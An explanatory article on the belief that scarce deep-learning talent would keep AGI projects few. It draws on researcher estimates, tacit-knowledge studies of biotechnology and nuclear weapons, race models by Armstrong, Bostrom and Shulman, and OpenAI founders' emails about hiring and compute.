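# Scarce research talent as a presumed barrier to building AGI

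## The belief and how a shortage of people could keep projects few

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. During the 2010s, many people in and around the field believed that only a small group of researchers could make real progress towards it, and that a few companies employed most of them. Guesses at the group's size ran from about fifty people to a few thousand. This seemed to imply that there would be only a few serious AGI projects, meaning organisations that aim to build general AI and have the people, money and computing power to train models near the leading edge. The number of projects matters for how AGI might arrive, because three or four developers can monitor one another and perhaps reach an agreement, which thirty probably cannot do.

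### Deep learning and the few who could do it

The belief developed around deep learning, a method for getting a computer to learn a task from examples. The program is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. To train the network, a researcher feeds in an example and measures how far the output is from the right answer. The computer then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, if all goes well, the network can, for example, label pictures it was not trained on.

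The basic idea dates from the 1980s, and for a long time most computer scientists thought it a dead end. That changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. With five guesses per picture, their network missed the right label about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Google, Facebook and others wanted the method at once, but found that hardly anyone knew how to use it.

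Experts were scarce partly because few people had kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion. In *AI Developments*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2014) traced the new methods mainly to one fairly small annual conference, then known as NIPS, and the recent breakthroughs to a group within it. A Canadian government programme had spent tens of millions on a hand-picked set of researchers, with Hinton leading and Yann LeCun of New York University advising. Although Britain had some of the leading groups, Lawrence thought its true experts numbered only in the tens.

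The other part was how people learned the work. Theory gave little guidance on how many layers to use, how large to make the starting weights or how big a step to take at each correction, and a bad choice usually produced a network that performed poorly, with no error message. Researchers learned to make these choices by training many networks, mostly alongside someone who had already trained more. Often they also had to write their own software to run the calculations on graphics chips, the processors that had made the Toronto network practical. This was in effect an apprenticeship, normally served as a doctorate. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the method's originators, estimated in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that the world had about fifty experts, many of them still graduate students.

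Much of the argument about scarce talent concerns three laboratories. Demis Hassabis and others founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the declared aim of building general AI. In December 2013 its researchers published a paper on a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image alone and beat an expert human at three of them. Google bought the company the following month, reportedly for more than $400 million.

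Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado started Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning team, in 2011, and Google merged it with DeepMind in 2023. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco that would develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Sutskever left Google to direct its research, and in early emails the founders worried about whether they could hire and keep researchers like him.

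### Three claims inside the belief

Anyone who thought that scarce talent would keep AGI projects few had to accept three separate claims.

1. The pool is small. Few people are elite researchers, able to produce or direct advances at the leading edge of AI, as opposed to applying methods that others have worked out.
2. A few employers hold most of the pool.
3. A project cannot start without members of the pool.

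The claim that few people had the skill looks sound for early 2014, at least if the skill is defined narrowly. Bengio and Lawrence were well placed to know, and many members of the community they described had met each other. Their figures are still impressions, since nobody had drawn up a list.

The evidence on concentration is rougher. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, told MIT Technology Review that his company employed "less than 50 percent but certainly more than 5 percent" of the leading experts in machine learning, the wider field to which deep learning belongs. That range is too wide to settle much. Bengio's estimates are more informative. He put about a dozen of the world's fifty deep learning experts at DeepMind, so by his figures Google acquired roughly a quarter of the supply when it bought the company. Google had acquired Hinton and several of his students the year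 before by buying their small company, and Facebook had hired LeCun. Of the three men usually named as the originators of deep learning, only Bengio had stayed wholly in a university.

The claim that no project can start without such people has the least evidence behind it. Google's $400 million purchase of DeepMind shows that it badly wanted the staff, but not that a company without them would have failed, since a buyer may pay for speed or to keep people away from a competitor. The claim is also easy to believe for the wrong reason, because it doesn't distinguish between leading the field and entering it. An organisation that wants to lead has to make new discoveries, and it is plausible that only a few people are good at that, whereas one that wants to enter has to reproduce what others have already done, perhaps a year or two late. Evidence that elite researchers make most of the discoveries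 bears on leading, but the number of projects depends on what it takes to enter.

### The ceiling on the number of projects

Put together, the three claims imply an upper limit:

projects ≤ (pool × share free to move) ÷ elite researchers needed per project

Suppose that the pool holds 300 people worldwide, that 30 per cent of them would leave their present employer for a new project, and that a project needs 10 of them. Then 90 people are available, enough to staff 9 projects. If all 300 were free to move, they could staff 30. The formula and its inputs are illustrative, not measured, but they show that even a very small pool can be enough for many projects, which talk of "scarce talent" tends to obscure. In this example, the number of projects falls from 30 to 9 because employers keep 70 per cent of the people.

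The result depends heavily on which estimate of the pool one uses. The figures below are still based on 10 people per project and are rounded down.

| Size of the pool | Projects if 30% are free to move | Projects if everyone is free to move |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5 |
| 300 | 9 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 300 |

If only fifty people have the necessary talent, scarcity alone is almost enough to keep projects few. If a few hundred have it, the number of projects stays small largely because those researchers are concentrated in a few places and remain there. If a few thousand have it, dozens of projects could form even with strong retention, so anyone who still expects only a handful needs another reason, such as the cost of computing power.

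When the share of people free to move is below 100 per cent, the ceiling counts only new projects. In the first example, the other 210 people work for employers that may well have AGI projects of their own, which would put the world total somewhat above nine. The ceiling also assumes that all the available people form teams of ten. In practice some would found companies that make products or go back to teaching, so the number of new projects would fall short of the ceiling.

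The inputs can also change. The share of researchers free to move depends on what rivals can offer. Norvig said Google attracted academics with its computing resources and the number of staff it could assign to them, and MIT Technology Review reported that Google had won Hinton over with the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's. An entrant with comparable machines would find more people willing to leave. The pool of researchers can grow too, as students finish their studies.

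The number of elite researchers each project needs is the most uncertain input and, in a sense, the most important. If a project needs 3 rather than 10, the number of newcomers rises from 9 to 30. If a project needs none, because capable engineers can work from what others have published, the size of the talent pool doesn't limit how many projects can enter the field.

### Why published papers may not be enough

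Deep-learning researchers published their work, and anyone could read DeepMind's Atari paper before Google bought the company. This raises the question of why a newcomer would need any of these researchers. The best answer available in the 2010s came from research on other technologies.

The central idea is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has fully put into words or symbols, so no document or computer file contains all of it. The standard example is riding a bicycle, because people who can ride cannot write instructions that would let a beginner do it on the first try. If a technology depends on skills like this, a rival can have every relevant paper and still be unable to reproduce it, because the missing knowledge passes from person to person through shared work.

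Biotechnology offers evidence that such skills can shape a whole industry. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published the basic technique for moving genes from one organism into another, and over the next fifteen years or so hundreds of American firms were founded to use it. In *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, a 1994 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 1998, Zucker, Darby and Brewer tried to explain where and when those firms appeared. They identified 337 "star" scientists around the world who by 1990 had reported more than 40 gene sequences or written at least 20 articles reporting them, and recorded where the stars and their co-authors worked at the time of each of 4,315 articles. They then divided the United States into 183 economic areas and, for every year from 1976 to 1989, compared the number of new biotechnology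 enterprises in each area with the number of stars actively publishing there, allowing for the quality of local universities, the number of venture capital firms, and local jobs and earnings.

Firms appeared where and when star scientists were active, and the link held after accounting for the universities. Venture capital looked like a good predictor until Zucker and colleagues added the scientists to the equation. Its effect then turned negative, which surprised them and which they could not fully explain. Because thriving firms might have attracted the stars, they also tried predicting the number of firms in each area at the start of 1990 using only the stars active between 1976 and 1980, before most of the firms existed, and still found the link.

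Their explanation is that the technique had "natural excludability" while it was new. A scientist had to learn it at the bench in a laboratory that already used it, and the early laboratories spread it mainly by taking people in. A patent licence did not supply the ability to do the work. *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* (Zucker and Darby, 1998), a summary of the wider research programme, reports a result that fits this explanation. Californian firms near productive university stars had more products in development, but only firms that had written articles jointly with a star had this advantage.

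So far this supports the necessity claim, but two numbers in the same study count against it. About 700 biotechnology enterprises were active in the United States by 1990, and only 134 stars had ever been active there. That is roughly five firms for every star (the study does not calculate this ratio). In the terms of the ceiling, the number of stars needed per project was well below one. Some 500 active co-authors of the stars also had the skill, and part of the industry did supporting work that required no gene splicing. The ratio does not apply to AGI, because a biotechnology start-up is a much smaller undertaking. Still, the industry became crowded even though rare people with unwritten skills largely determined where its firms began.

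Nuclear weapons design is a harsher case because secrecy cut most newcomers off from anyone who had done the work before. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that skills held only by people were crucial to this work. They drew on the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, and the record of later national programmes. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

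At Los Alamos the planners thought that the hard physics was mostly done and made room for about forty people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000, in large part because practical matters that had looked simple were not. Four decades on, the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed still described their work as a matter of judgement, which their very large computer programs could not replace. One of them had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and found that he could not. A newcomer with the right physics needed five years "to become useful" and perhaps ten to train fully. By one designer's count the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. (That this matches Bengio's figure for deep learning is a coincidence, though a nice one.)

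These designers had an interest in saying that their work depended on experience, because some of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the claim strengthened their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but note that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of unwritten skill either.

The later Soviet and British programmes give a rough idea of how much a lack of know-how slows a project. The Soviet team had Stalin's full support and a detailed description of the first American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Its copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original, and its design laboratory needed many times the 70 people its leader had asked for. Britain took five years, even with more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Much of this time went into producing the nuclear material, so, as the two sociologists acknowledge, the delay is a poor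 measure of the effect of missing know-how alone.

But both programmes succeeded, as did those of France and China. Of the four, only Britain's had extensive personal contact with people who had done it before. The lack of insiders added years of work and required many more staff, but it did not stop a determined state from succeeding. This effect is weaker than the necessity claim requires.

### How the advantage wears off

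Exclusion of this kind does not last. In biotechnology it ended mainly because universities taught the methods to more people. By the end of the 1980s, discovering a gene sequence no longer earned a doctorate at a major American university, and the methods were becoming something any good graduate school could teach. The stars' hold on the industry loosened at about the same time. In data from Zucker and colleagues, the stars' effect on the founding of new firms virtually disappears after 1985. Zucker and Darby (1996), in *Star scientists and institutional transformation*, estimate that the stars' know-how had extraordinary value for some 10 to 15 years after the 1973 discovery.

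MacKenzie and Spinardi point to other things that help a latecomer. Knowing that a task is possible helps a lot because it justifies the expense and discourages people from giving up after early failures. A latecomer can often buy equipment that the pioneers had to build, and can hire people from neighbouring industries who already have much of the skill. It may also accept a crude result, and in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, they allowed that they could not rule out a fairly quick route in that case. Equipment alone is not enough, however. Iraq bought a great deal of it from Western companies and still had no weapon after some fifteen years, partly because of an Israeli air raid on its reactor and partly because it lacked skilled staff.

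Deep learning met most of these conditions early. After 2012 it was common knowledge that large networks worked. The graphics chips were ordinary retail goods, and plenty of physicists, statisticians and software engineers had the background to retrain. Universities were responding too. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that he planned to go from four graduate students to fifteen within the year. Programs, unlike laboratory techniques, can also be copied exactly. But the skills needed were changing. Training a model a hundred times bigger brings problems that do not arise with a small one, and researchers could learn to handle them only inside an organisation that owned the machines. Large companies could therefore keep developing new unwritten skills while the old ones spread to outsiders.

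If advantages lasted as long as they did in biotechnology, one that began in 2012 would have run out between 2022 and 2027. The starting date is debatable because the underlying method was already old. A software field might also well move faster than one that depends on laboratory work.

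## What strategy writers and laboratory founders expected

Strategy writers and the founders of OpenAI both left a record of how many AGI projects they expected and why. The strategy writers, several of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to work out how a race to build AGI might go. They hardly mentioned a shortage of researchers, and when one of them expected a single project to dominate, it was usually for some other reason. OpenAI's founders, who had a laboratory to staff, were close to obsessed with the shortage, at least in the first year.

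### One team with a secret

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued for weeks, on a blog they both wrote for, about whether one small team could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian charity focused on the risks of advanced AI. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University.

Yudkowsky thought that a small team could build AGI. In his argument, a team finds a good enough design for an AI that can rewrite its own software. Each improved version is better at finding further improvements, so the process might finish before any rival catches up. He also suspected that researchers needed only a few more insights to find such a design. Human brains seem to differ fairly modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. If that comparison is a fair guide, the winning team needs to have the right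 idea first, but it doesn't need a large staff or budget.

Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool. It has chosen a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on a burst of mutual improvement while keeping the main results to itself. Hanson asked readers to judge the plan as a venture capitalist would. Such bursts usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He expected AI to advance through many small improvements, made by many organisations that copy and buy one another's work.

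Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about the value of a single insight, not the supply of researchers. Yudkowsky expected few contenders because whoever had a secret insight could use it quickly. One could read a view about talent into his argument, since a team that sees what everyone else has missed is presumably unusual. But the team's advantage would come from the insight, which less gifted rivals could also use if it leaked. Hanson expected many contenders because he doubted that any one insight would be worth so much.

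Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these questions to a wide audience, is less committed. Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Oxford institute, thought the size of the successful project would depend on the route. Copying a human brain into a computer would take many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment, so he expected a big, well-funded project. He was unsure about AI itself, which might need a very large research programme or only a small group, and wrote that "a lone hacker scenario cannot be excluded". Decades of work by scientists around the world might leave just one breakthrough to make, and a few people might then put everything together. He thought this more likely if the design turned out to be simple or if most of the earlier work was public.

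The lone-hacker case is nearly the opposite of a talent barrier, because almost anyone with the right idea can enter and no one can count the contenders in advance.

Bostrom took seriously the possibility that a single project would end up in control, based on how long the "takeoff" might last, his term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, probably only one project will be going through it at any moment, even if many others are a few months behind. If it lasts for years, several could go through it together. His forecast of one dominant project is therefore compatible with either few or many projects entering the race.

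Bostrom does cite people in the book as a reason why leads are hard to keep. Organisations run by humans have trouble guarding their trade secrets, and he suggested that a project run largely by an AI might not, because its parts would have no separate interests. On this account, a laboratory's researchers are partly a risk to its lead, because the people a rival would need to catch up can leave and join that rival.

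Readers of the book mostly followed his emphasis. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one thread discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of total output. (A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is ten trillion, about an eighth of the world economy in 2014.) A 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces, and he thought governments would be more likely to seize such a firm's assets than to give way to it. He could imagine a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources suddenly holding 90 per cent, but only if people abruptly changed their minds about which resources mattered.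 The commenters debated money, force and speed, and assumed that the project had the staff it needed.

### The number of teams as an input

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the competition. It is the clearest case of a strategy text in which the number of projects matters a great deal but is never explained.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it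 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. It is easiest to follow when every team knows how capable the others are. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin *d* and takes precautions *s*. The second team has two options.

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so this is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team.
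- It can cut its own precautions to just below *s* − *d*, which is enough to win. This is worth about *s* − *d*.

Cutting precautions is worthwhile whenever *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore cannot take more precautions than *d*/*e* without losing the race to a less careful rival. The chance of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*, or zero if the lead is at least *e*.

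More teams mean more danger because they shrink the leader's advantage. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling *μ*, and the higher the ceiling, the more skill counts relative to risk-taking. The average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and about 3 per cent with thirty. The figures below follow from these rules when enmity is at its maximum.

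| Number of teams | Average chance of disaster, skill matters little (*μ* = 1) | Average chance of disaster, skill matters more (*μ* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |
| 30 | 97% | 87% |

These are not forecasts, since every input is invented, but they show why people who worried about AGI cared how many projects there would be. When skill matters a lot, two teams are fairly safe, but adding many more removes most of that safety because one of them is usually close behind the leader. *Racing to the precipice* also reports, in its abstract, the surprising result that information about rivals raises the risk. A team that knows it is only just behind also knows how little safety it would have to give up to take the lead.

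The model in *Racing to the Precipice* is not specific to AI. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* notes, it fits any technology in which the first team to succeed takes a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by taking fewer precautions. It represents each team's capability as a single number, which could stand for researchers, machines or money. It also draws each team's capability independently, so adding a thirtieth team takes nothing from the other twenty-nine. If researchers were really scarce, the new team would have to hire them away from other teams. It would be weak and would weaken those teams, and the race might become more or less close depending on which teams it hired from. A model of a talent-limited race would need to include this effect, which *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out.

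### What openness would leave scarce

By 2017 the large laboratories were publishing most of their research, and OpenAI had put openness into its name. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what would happen if developers released all their algorithms and code as they developed them. He expected a closer race, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the front. A leader that needed six months for safety work might then be unable to pause without losing its lead. A larger group of close rivals would also be more likely to include at least one that would go ahead without safeguards.

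In this argument, secrecy limits the number of projects while research is closed, and compute and data limit it once research is open. Bostrom did not list skilled people among the things that would still separate developers, which is odd because he came close to saying so elsewhere in the same paper. He wrote that ideas spread partly through the movement of staff and interns, that copying an idea takes time and effort, and that firms do original research partly to build up the skill to use other people's. These points could support an argument from tacit knowledge, but he did not make one. Lack of contact with people who hired researchers does not explain the omission, since his acknowledgements thank Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the three founders of DeepMind.

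A footnote contains the nearest thing in this literature to a theory of how many people a project needs. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building AGI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher comes upon any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years has each idea with probability

*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

(here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718) and has all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* people working together finds ideas *n* times as fast. Its probability of having each idea is

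*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

and its chance of success is *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the individual.

If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any one idea in the time available, and a group of ten has a 63 per cent chance. The group is therefore between six and seven times as likely to succeed if one idea is missing, and about 13,000 times as likely if five are. Small groups have almost no chance when research is secret, because every project has to find all the ideas itself, but if research is public and only one idea remains, a small group's chance is roughly proportional to its size.

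Openness therefore brings more rivals close to the front and makes small rivals worth worrying about. Both effects count against the idea that scarce talent would be a barrier. But all researchers in the model are equally good, which leaves out the differences in ability that believers in scarce talent cared about. If one person in a thousand found key ideas a hundred times faster than the rest, ten of those people would match a thousand ordinary ones, and where they worked would matter a great deal.

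### The founders and the best fifty

OpenAI's founders privately held the view that is missing from the strategy texts. Their emails became public because Elon Musk later sued the company and Sam Altman. On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the message, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and added that "we could get many of the top ~50 to work on it". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

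Altman's "top ~50" is an explicit argument from talent. He assumed that a project becomes serious by hiring particular people, and that there were few enough of them for one new organisation to hire a large share. The figure matches Bengio's estimate from the year before, though nothing in the email indicates where Altman got it. But Bengio was estimating how many experts existed, whereas even a field of ten thousand experts has a top fifty. Altman's phrase is therefore evidence of whom he wanted to hire, but little evidence of how many others could have done the work.

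People looking back on this period sometimes speak of "a few hundred researchers". That phrase doesn't seem to come from the founders' published emails or from the strategy writers. It is best taken as a rough summary of a range from about fifty to thousands.

In June Altman proposed that the project start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, California, and grow from there. That was a strikingly small team, given that he had just invoked the Manhattan Project. Musk agreed to the whole plan.

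At this stage, the founders seem to have wanted money largely so they could recruit people. In November, Greg Brockman, who was doing the recruiting, circulated a draft announcement that gave a funding figure of $100 million. Musk objected that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. A few days before the launch, he reminded Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

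On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and that its people were cornering recruits at the NIPS conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay immediately. Musk asked whether Ilya Sutskever had given a firm yes, offered to call anyone who was wavering, and called it his absolute top priority. Within the hour, Altman told him that Sutskever had given his word. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that they were hopelessly outnumbered and that recruiting the best people was their most important task. He advised them to look for brilliant people who had not yet finished a degree and hire them before they made their breakthroughs, which fits badly with the idea of a fixed pool of fifty.

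Two months later Sutskever stated the talent theory most plainly. Musk had written that he was surprised the field was taking so long, and that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year. Sutskever answered, in an email OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing. "Powerful ideas are produced by top people," he wrote, and large clusters of computers helped but mattered less. He added in brackets that computers might also be too slow and that there was no way to tell.

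A few days later, Brockman asked how far he should go in bidding for new staff, and described one candidate, Ian Goodfellow, as one of the top two scientists in the field not yet at OpenAI. Musk told him to go higher, writing that without the best people in the world, "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

These remarks are about reaching AGI first. Musk feared that DeepMind would do so, and Sutskever was explaining where new ideas come from. Neither was asking whether a second-rate team could follow a year or two behind, though a later reply from Sutskever hints that he would have said yes. In January 2016 someone had sent Musk an essay arguing that open research was dangerous. Sutskever's reply described the essay's worry that OpenAI would publish everything and an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware would use it to build an unsafe AI. He accepted this as a reason to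 share less as AGI drew nearer. Because the person in this scenario needs only hardware and published research, Sutskever was treating elite researchers as dispensable for using the methods, within two months of treating them as essential for discovering them.

### The turn to compute and money

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. This departed from the earlier view that clusters played a lesser role, and he explained what had changed. Until recently, a company with thousands of machines could run many experiments side by side but could not run any single experiment much faster than a university could, so a well-staffed academic group could compete with Google. Then several research groups worked out how to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, which let them run an experiment a hundred times bigger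 in about the same time. As a result, the smallest cluster needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. He wrote that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two. Musk replied by asking for the cheapest way to ensure that computing power was not a constraint.

Sutskever developed the point a month later. He wrote that "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found" if researchers have enough hardware to run the right experiments in a week or so, much as physicists would soon understand the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. He thought AGI might be possible with less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

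The founders still saw talent as a constraint alongside compute. OpenAI's version of the same email includes a request to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020 because "we're now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". But the kind of person they wanted had changed, since smart people trying out ideas are a larger and more replaceable group than the best fifty. In January 2018 Brockman proposed that OpenAI, which had about 40 people at the start of 2017, grow to 900 by the end of 2020, eighteen times the size of Altman's top fifty. Many of the 900 would no doubt have been engineers and support staff, but Brockman would not have proposed such a plan if he thought only fifty people in the world could contribute.

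Meanwhile the sums were growing, and in August 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the others, reported that Brockman and Sutskever expected the data centre alone to cost $100 million and wanted to raise much more than that. The founders agreed that they would need a company that could take investment, then argued over who would control it. During that dispute, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed. Although the whole enterprise had depended on Sutskever agreeing to join two years earlier, they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was really on its way to AGI.

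In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who by then directed AI at Musk's company Tesla, sent Musk a tally of papers submitted to a leading deep-learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had between 20 and 30 each. Musk concluded that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that everyone except Google was heading for irrelevance. Karpathy agreed about the danger. He suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. He also thought that others could reimplement any published advance almost at once, and that an advance was inert without scale.

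If Karpathy was right about reimplementation, the claim that no project can start without elite researchers is false, and doing open research on a small budget simply helped Google. He was well placed to judge how easily a good researcher could reproduce a paper, but he did not discuss whether people without his training could do it.

In his defence of OpenAI, Brockman listed eight breakthroughs that specialists admired and noted where each had happened. Three of them, including the Toronto image-recognition network, were the work of graduate students whom OpenAI and Google later hired. Brockman drew up the list from memory to impress a funder, so it is limited evidence, but it suggests that a company could employ most of the established talent and still be unable to stop the next important idea from appearing elsewhere.

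Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to the contest with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose investors could earn a limited return. A draft of the announcement says that OpenAI had been unable to raise enough money as a non-profit and would need many billions for computing and for attracting and keeping talented people.

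The number of serious projects the founders expected barely changed. In 2015 the rivals were Google with DeepMind, then Facebook, and OpenAI if it could hire well enough. By 2018 Musk thought there might soon be only Google. The founders still expected few projects, but their reason was now the cost of computers instead of the scarcity of talent. Anyone who had expected few projects only because researchers were scarce ought to have become less sure as the founders' attention moved to money, because outsiders can raise money. Musk doubted that OpenAI could raise enough. He was wrong about that, though he seems to have been right about how much it would need.

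### How far to trust the emails

The emails are better evidence of what the founders feared than of what a project needs, and the writers usually wanted something. Altman's warning about DeepMind's counteroffers was secondhand and came with a request for higher pay. Sutskever was himself one of the top people he credited with powerful ideas, and he was asking the project's main funder for hardware when he wrote that hardware sets the limits. Karpathy ended his bleak assessment by recommending to the head of Tesla, his employer, that OpenAI attach itself to the company. These interests don't make the writers insincere, but the shift in emphasis from talent to compute partly reflects what the laboratory needed to buy next.

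Sutskever's forecasts from July 2017 are a further reason for care. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and he thought there was a real chance that the right algorithm would produce AGI overnight on the computers of four years later. He was a superb researcher who was badly wrong about some timings, and his confidence that enough hardware would bring forth the right algorithms came in the same message. (His prediction of convincing chatbots, also within three years, has aged much better.)

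These messages surfaced in a lawsuit, and OpenAI released its own selection under a heading that favors its side of the case. Several passages are redacted, including part of the message in which Brockman set out his hiring plan. The published copies also differ in places. In September 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Altman that he and Brockman had been about to make a final commitment. The copy from Internal Tech Emails says "given the non-solicit agreement", presumably a promise not to recruit one another's staff, while OpenAI's copy says "even the non-solicit agreement". Such differences change little. The lack of DeepMind's and Google's side of the hiring contest is a bigger gap, because we know what OpenAI's founders believed their rivals were doing but not what the rivals thought.

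OpenAI's founders feared that a few firms had already secured the researchers who mattered, but they started a laboratory anyway. That decision is better evidence of what they expected than their writing is. OpenAI launched with nine technical founding members, five of whom came from deep-learning research. Of those five, Sutskever had finished his doctorate some years before, and the others were at or near the end of theirs. The remaining four founding members were mainly software engineers. Google and DeepMind, which had far more money and staff, tried to prevent the hiring and failed.

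In the earlier calculation of the maximum number of projects, OpenAI would count as a new entrant with about five elite researchers, or fewer if only people with an established record qualify. If there were 300 such researchers in the world and 30 per cent were free to move, there would have been enough for 18 projects of that size. OpenAI's success does not show that 17 others would also have succeeded. It had unusually rich and famous backers and recruited one of the most sought-after researchers alive. It may also have made things harder for later entrants, since the most mobile people had already moved. But the founders' own experience is hard to reconcile with their theory that the field belonged to whoever had the best fifty people, since they entered it with a handful, most of them just out of graduate school or still there.

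## How many people could do the work

OpenAI's founders knew roughly how many people they wanted, but they had no count of the people who could have staffed a rival. Several companies and researchers estimated that number between 2014 and 2020. Their estimates range from about fifty to more than 720,000, mostly because they disagreed about whom to count.

### Fifty experts or 720,000

The smallest estimates came from two researchers judging their own colleagues in early 2014. Yoshua Bengio put the number of experts at fifty worldwide, and Neil Lawrence put it in the "tens" in Britain. Neither required long experience. Bengio included graduate students, and Lawrence wrote in *AI Developments* that DeepMind had hired much of its staff from among recent PhD graduates of leading British groups.

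The best-known figure came from Element AI, a Montreal start-up that sold AI systems to other companies. In October 2017 the *New York Times* cited its estimate that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could tackle serious AI research, and other outlets soon repeated it, including Slate in *Silicon Valley Is Gobbling Up A.I. Experts*. Element AI explained only the following February that the number was a rough count of people active at academic AI conferences over the previous seven years.

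By then it had a new method, which Bloomberg described in an article that appears as IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018). Element AI searched LinkedIn, the professional networking site, for profiles that met three conditions:

- a doctorate, with a limit on when the person had earned it
- a mention of technical terms such as deep learning, computer vision or robotics
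- coding experience with Python, a general programming language, or with TensorFlow or Theano, two software libraries for building neural networks

Element AI found that about 22,000 people qualified, and about 3,000 of them were looking for work. It also found about 5,000 people who were publishing papers and presenting at academic conferences. When it dropped the limit on when people had earned their doctorates, its total rose to at most 90,000.

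One search setting therefore changed the answer fourfold, and the published accounts disagree on what the setting was. According to Bloomberg, the search covered people who had earned doctorates since 2015. According to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*, the doctorate had to date from 2015 or earlier, so that candidates would have some work experience. That reason is sensible, but BetaKit's version fits the totals badly, because about 68,000 of the 90,000 people would then have finished their doctorates within about two years.

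The search also worked poorly outside the West. FactorDaily published a breakdown with 9,010 of these researchers in the United States, 413 in China and 386 in India. The Chinese figure mostly reflects how few people in China used LinkedIn, so it is not a believable measure of Chinese research.

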